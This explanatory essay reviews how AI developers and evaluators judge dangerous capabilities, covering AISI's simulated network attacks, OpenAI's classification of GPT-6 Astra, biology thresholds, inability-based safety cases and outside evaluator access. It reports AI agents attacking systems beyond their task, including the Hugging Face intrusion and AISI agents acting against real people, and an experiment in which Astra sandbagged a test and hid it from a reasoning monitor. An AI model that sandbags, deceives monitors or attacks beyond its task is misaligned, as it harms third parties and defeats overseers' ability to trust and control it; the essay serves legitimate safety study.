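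A threshold still depends on a risk model, but most of that model is unstated. A company that calls help for novices intolerable assumes that enough novices would try, that some would get the materials, and that existing defences would not stop them. If any of these assumptions is wrong, an AI model could cross the threshold without adding much risk, or stay below it and still add a good deal.

### AISI's simulated network attack

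In The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI uses for testing, an agent tries to steal data from a protected internal database. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and the agent has to scout the network, steal passwords, move between computers and work out how unfamiliar programs function.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

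The rise from three to six is weak evidence by itself, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation focused on industrial equipment, which no model had done before. Version changes can easily mislead people. People disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of the dispute to tests of an earlier version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks were also close to saturated, so they could not show the gap that opened later.

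AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in. The simulation leaves out several things that a real attacker would face:

- The agent starts inside the network, so the test does not cover breaking in.
- Nobody is watching, and there is little of the security software that many companies use.
- The agent pays no penalty for setting off an alarm, whereas a real company might shut the attacker out after the first attempt.

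These gaps belong to the access and defences steps of the risk model. The test also cannot say how many criminals would try.

AISI has since narrowed one of the gaps by testing models on a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours.

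People can no longer dismiss such results by saying that the simulated networks are badly secured. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also warns that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop the models from helping with an attack.

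### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. "Hardened" means that the owner has added protections against attack.

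On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September, the first time the company had placed any model at this level.

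The evidence, most of it in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), varies in quality. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the program that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspects the score is too high because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

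OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack real products in a laboratory, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke out of a widely used browser, though that copy turned out to lack some of its normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it started with an ordinary user account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

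The outside evidence is less clear. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks involving real software and devices, compared with 34 for Sol, and found new flaws in a database system, a browser and a phone. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven tasks in the hardest group. OpenAI's setup may have produced better results because Irregular tested the model without internet access. OpenAI and Irregular also chose different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

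OpenAI published two successes against hardened products, but its own definition refers to "many" systems. It withheld the products' names to protect their users, so outsiders cannot check its inference from two successes to many systems. The classification was still reasonable as a precaution, because a mistaken Critical rating would delay a product and block some legitimate work, while a mistaken High rating could leave a very capable attack tool with too few safeguards. Astra's later success on Zero Energy is further evidence, mainly for the second condition.

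A Critical rating describes a model before safeguards, so it isn't a finding that the released product is too dangerous. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It could not remove the capability, so it tried to reduce two other factors in a risk model, access and attempts. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. On prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. However, a serious attack needs many answers, and OpenAI also monitors conversations and accounts.

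The safeguards also have to stop Astra from attacking anyone on its own initiative. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion and checked whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A week after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that the lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

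Limits on access also reduce risk less as other models catch up. AISI found that the best freely downloadable model it tested, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap held for Astra's abilities, a comparable model could become available for criminals to download sometime between January and April 2027, and no company could then monitor or ban them. The gap may differ for Astra's rarer skills, but a risk estimate that assumes restricted access should give a date after which it no longer applies.

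### Two biology thresholds

Under OpenAI's biology thresholds, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job without people. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached High but not Critical.

For High, the company assumes that the main obstacle for novices is practical laboratory skill, including knowledge that scientists seldom write down. It used four sets of written questions about it. Because Astra often refuses to answer, OpenAI also calculated a score in which every refusal counts as a correct answer:

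| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests by the adjusted score but only two by the raw score. On the test of unwritten knowledge, the result depends entirely on how the 16 questions Astra refused, out of 60, are scored. Counting them all as correct almost certainly overstates what Astra knows, but counting them all as wrong probably understates it.

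The written tests also conflict with the laboratory trial, which found no clear benefit for novices. OpenAI gave more weight to the written tests, which is sensible because the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit and used models that are now old. It calls the High rating precautionary and accepts that further laboratory studies could overturn it. The rating therefore means that Astra might help a novice, and it should not be cited as proof that Astra does.

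To test for the Critical level, OpenAI measured how well Astra could predict the effects of changes to proteins and viruses, using four tests. A version of Astra without safety refusals also attempted most of them. Astra missed the threshold on every test, narrowly on one about a virus used in gene therapy (0.53 against 0.60) and by a wide margin on one about how coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.75). OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary and set them partly by asking 14 outside experts.

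By contrast, SecureBio tested Astra independently and found that Astra gave the first answer to receive full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening. But SecureBio's reviewers doubted that the method would be practical, and Astra's average score on the test was almost the same as Sol's.

OpenAI reasons that an attacker must complete every step, so weakness at one step is enough to keep a model below Critical. This works if every dangerous route requires the skill the model lacks. But the threshold concerns help for experts, and an expert already skilled in biological design might need the model only for other parts of the work. The four tests would not measure how much it helped with those.

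### The argument from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three common types. A developer can argue that the model cannot do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent it (control), or that the model would not try to do it (alignment). OpenAI's case on new biological threats rests largely on inability.

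This is the simplest of the three, because a model that really cannot help an attacker needs no safeguard against helping. But it depends on five assumptions:

1. Every serious route to the harm requires the ability that the developer tested.
2. A model with that ability would pass the test.
3. The testers got as much out of the model as a determined attacker could.
4. The model was not holding back.
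5. The result will still apply when people give the model new tools or the developer updates it.

A protein test that OpenAI has now retired shows the problem with the second assumption. Sol scored 7.6% and Astra, a stronger model, scored zero. Each question had five candidates, one of them right, so a model given this information could have scored about 20% by guessing. Astra's zero may reflect the test's format more than the model's ability in biology, though taken at face value it would have been the most reassuring result in the system card.

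The fourth assumption is getting harder to check. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught under 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect secret sandbagging. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can deceive testers but not whether it is inclined to.

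Progress weakens the argument in other ways. When models fail a test by a wide margin, errors in elicitation hardly matter, but when they are close to passing, a better scaffold can change the result. Developers then need harder tests, which take time to build. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the first Astra models to attempt it could already solve it.

Once a developer cannot show that its model is unable to cause serious harm, it has to argue from control or alignment instead. OpenAI made that change for cybersecurity between August and September. Control and alignment arguments are harder to support with tests because they have to cover attacks and situations that nobody has thought of yet. An inability argument can also fail when the model isn't dangerous, if the test was easier than the real task.

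### Checks on the companies' judgement

Developers set the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide how to act on the results. Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

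All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Their frameworks use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. OpenAI's phrase "many hardened" systems is similarly vague. The review scored written commitments, not conduct, so a company could behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The review also took its standard from earlier work by some of the people who conducted it.

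Vague wording has a legal advantage for developers. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and a promise with no clear meaning is harder to break. It also matters when a company chooses its risk criteria. Ziosi and colleagues place this step in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. If a company revises a threshold after seeing a model's score, outsiders can't tell whether it has improved the test or relaxed the standard.

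Outside evaluators could help, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that they often get little access, little information and only days to work. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might be enough |
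|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, with minimal information about the model | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internal data, with substantial information about it | A large rise in capability |
| AL3 | Examine and retrain the model, with comprehensive information | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

Giving evaluators more access should reduce both missed abilities and false alarms. An evaluator who can retrain a model may uncover a hidden ability, and one with time to rerun a test may find that an alarming result was a fluke. More access also makes leaks of trade secrets or dangerous methods more likely, and takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods that auditors use in other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms.

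Evaluation practice in 2026 was mixed. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of Astra without biology refusals, which is far more useful for testing than ordinary chat access. But AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors could follow Astra's reasoning when it worked as an agent. Evaluators can also cause delays themselves. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its agents acted against real people, and resumed most testing only around the start of October.

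### How much evidence to wait for

Governments often have to decide before these questions have answers. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first.

This dilemma is harder to resolve for some measures than for others. A government can repeal a reporting rule that proves useless, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Weaker evidence can justify choosing the reversible option when one mistake is much easier to undo than the other. This doesn't settle cases in which both mistakes would do serious harm, such as a long ban on a system that might also help defenders or doctors.

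Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence can bias policy. Some risks are harder to study than others, and companies control much of the access that researchers need. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used similar demands to delay regulation. They therefore propose that governments first adopt rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules.

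Critics can reply that the comparison with tobacco proves little about AI, since people with good motives also ask for evidence, and that a company's dislike of a weakly supported warning does not make the warning stronger. Rules that produce evidence also cost money, which small developers can least afford. These objections are fair against strict rules based on speculation, but weaker against the proposed rules, which would help reveal false alarms as well as real dangers. The proposal's main weakness is that a government with more evidence still will not know when to act unless it has decided in advance what finding would be enough.

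Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that examining the model is the right way to judge risk. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model, in measures such as email filters and software updates. The invoice example supports their view, because a phone call to the supplier did more to reduce losses than any plausible change to the model could have.

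The argument is weaker where defenders get no second chance. A bank can tighten its checks after the first thousand frauds, but a city can't prevent an epidemic that has already begun. Later defences also take time to build. A hospital with old computers may need years to replace them, while attackers get a new model within months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's testing, before any customer was involved.

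Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the Hugging Face case supports their view, since the way OpenAI had set up the test and isolated its systems made the agents' attack possible. That is largely right, but a less capable model in the same setup would probably have done no damage. For fraud and other frequent, recoverable harms, spending on defences will usually do more good than another test of the model. For rare and irreversible harms, a capability test may be the only timely warning, even though it measures just one step of the risk.
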